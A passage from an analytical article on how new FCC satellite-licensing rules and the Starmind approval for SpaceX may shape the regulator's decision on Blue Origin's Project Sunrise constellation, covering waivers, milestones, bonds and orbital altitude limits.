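This choice suits Blue Origin because Project Sunrise needs radio only for steering its satellites, which gives the company little reason to accept a bond and short deadlines in return for priority for that project. TeraWave's customers, however, would depend on radio. If Blue Origin wants priority for TeraWave, it might have only nine years to finish that network but 14 to finish Project Sunrise.

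Under the order, applicants will also rely more on standard certifications in their submissions, and the FCC will "default to yes" for applications that comply with its rules. Staff will concentrate on exceptions such as waiver requests, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 2*. The FCC had proposed a separate fast track that would have excluded applications with certain complications, including waivers, but DLA Piper (2026) reports that it dropped this distinction from the final rules. A waiver request therefore will not move an application to a slower category, but staff will still give it individual attention.

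The new rules did not take effect immediately after the July vote. FCC rules usually take effect at least 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Rules that require companies to submit new information also need clearance from the White House budget office, so different parts of a large order can take effect on different dates.

The Starmind approval is the best evidence of how the FCC will treat pending applications. SpaceX applied in January under the old rules, but the FCC set milestones that fit the new rules and, according to Canales, also applied the new bond rules. The agency would need a good reason to hold Blue Origin, which applied seven weeks later, to the old requirements.

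### What this means for Blue Origin's requests

The middle column below gives the FCC's treatment of Starmind. The last column is inference.

| Blue Origin's request | Starmind | Project Sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected use of two radio bands | Approved in the same bands, for backup and emergencies | Likely approval, perhaps without routine use |
| No processing round | Terms that fit a system outside a round | Likely approval |
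| No deployment milestones | Four milestones over 14 years | Probably the same schedule |
| No bond | New bond rules applied | Probably no bond |
| Incomplete data in Schedule S | Approved after SpaceX submitted three sample satellites and a detailed sample layout | Likely approval if Blue Origin adds the number of satellites at each altitude |
| Design details and debris plan to follow later | SpaceX did not request this waiver | Uncertain |
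| Orbits from 500 to 1,800 km | Approved from 500 to 1,002 km | Lower orbits likely, higher ones doubtful for now |

The new rules make four of Blue Origin's six waivers largely unnecessary: the two on processing rounds, the one on the bond, and most of the one on milestones. On the 14-year schedule, Blue Origin would need 5,160 satellites after nine years, 25,800 after twelve and all 51,600 after fourteen.

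That schedule would give Blue Origin more time to increase its launch rate, but it would hardly lower the rate it eventually needs. If satellites last five years, only those launched in the five years before a deadline would still be working. If each satellite weighs one tonne and each New Glenn carries 40, Blue Origin would need an average of 26 launches a year before the 10% deadline, 129 before the halfway deadline and 258 before the final one. At its licensed rate of 12 launches a year, it would miss even the 10% deadline.

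Other operators would also have to wait a long time to learn how many satellites to expect, because Blue Origin could meet its obligations for the first nine years by keeping just one in orbit.

### The higher orbits

The FCC's caution above 600 km makes sense, because a satellite that fails there can stay in orbit for decades or centuries. SpaceX had not specified which disposal method it would use at which altitude, so the FCC could hardly judge the risk.

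The FCC had taken a similar approach to Starlink in January 2026, when it deferred a decision on 14,988 second-generation satellites. SatNews describes these as the satellites meant for orbits above 600 km.

About 92% of Blue Origin's altitude range is above 600 km, and 61% is above the highest orbit approved for Starmind. Blue Origin has an advantage over SpaceX because it plans to bring all its satellites down, so it does not need the FCC to approve several kinds of disposal. But it has not shown how much propellant the satellites would carry or how reliable their thrusters would be.

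An altitude limit of 1,002 km would not necessarily make the constellation smaller. About 52 planes of 1,000 satellites each would fit between 500 and 1,002 km if the planes were 9.7 km apart in altitude, which is within the 5 to 10 km separation that press reports give. But the satellites would share that entire altitude range with Starmind, so the FCC would probably require the two companies to coordinate.

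A limit of 600 km would be much more restrictive. Planes 5 to 10 km apart would leave room for only about 10,000 to 20,000 satellites, though New Glenn would probably take years to launch even that many.

### What the FCC is likely to decide

The most likely outcome is that the FCC grants a conditional license for the lower orbits and defers a decision on the higher ones until Blue Origin submits a debris plan. This would closely follow the Starmind decision and let Blue Origin continue developing its satellites. The FCC could also license the full range of orbits on condition that Blue Origin obtain approval for its final design before launch, but those terms would be more generous than SpaceX's.

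The FCC could instead return the application as incomplete, and Blue Origin could file again under Part 100. This seems less likely because staff have already accepted the application for review. Having to refile would not necessarily be a serious setback, since Blue Origin has announced no launch date for the satellites and would not need most of the waivers it requested under the new rules.

Outright rejection is the least likely result. The FCC has just approved a constellation 19 times as large, for the same purpose and in the same radio bands, over similar objections. The most prominent opponent of Starmind was Amazon Leo, and Amazon now owns part of Blue Origin.

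### A license is only a maximum

FCC approval would allow Blue Origin to launch up to 51,600 satellites but would not require it to launch any. The agency mainly examines radio interference, debris and compliance with its rules. It does not judge whether the satellites would make money or whether the company can afford them.

Starlink is by far the largest constellation ever built, but it is still much smaller than SpaceX's plans for it. SpaceX has sought permission for about 42,000 Starlink satellites and has approval for roughly 19,400. It had a little over 10,000 in orbit in March 2026.

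SpaceX also abandoned one constellation after the FCC had licensed it. In 2018 the agency approved 7,518 satellites that would have used the V-band, a range of high radio frequencies. SpaceX later decided to put V-band equipment on its second-generation Starlink satellites instead of building the separate system, and the FCC changed the license to reflect this. Blue Origin could similarly get a license for Project Sunrise and then shrink, redesign or drop the project.
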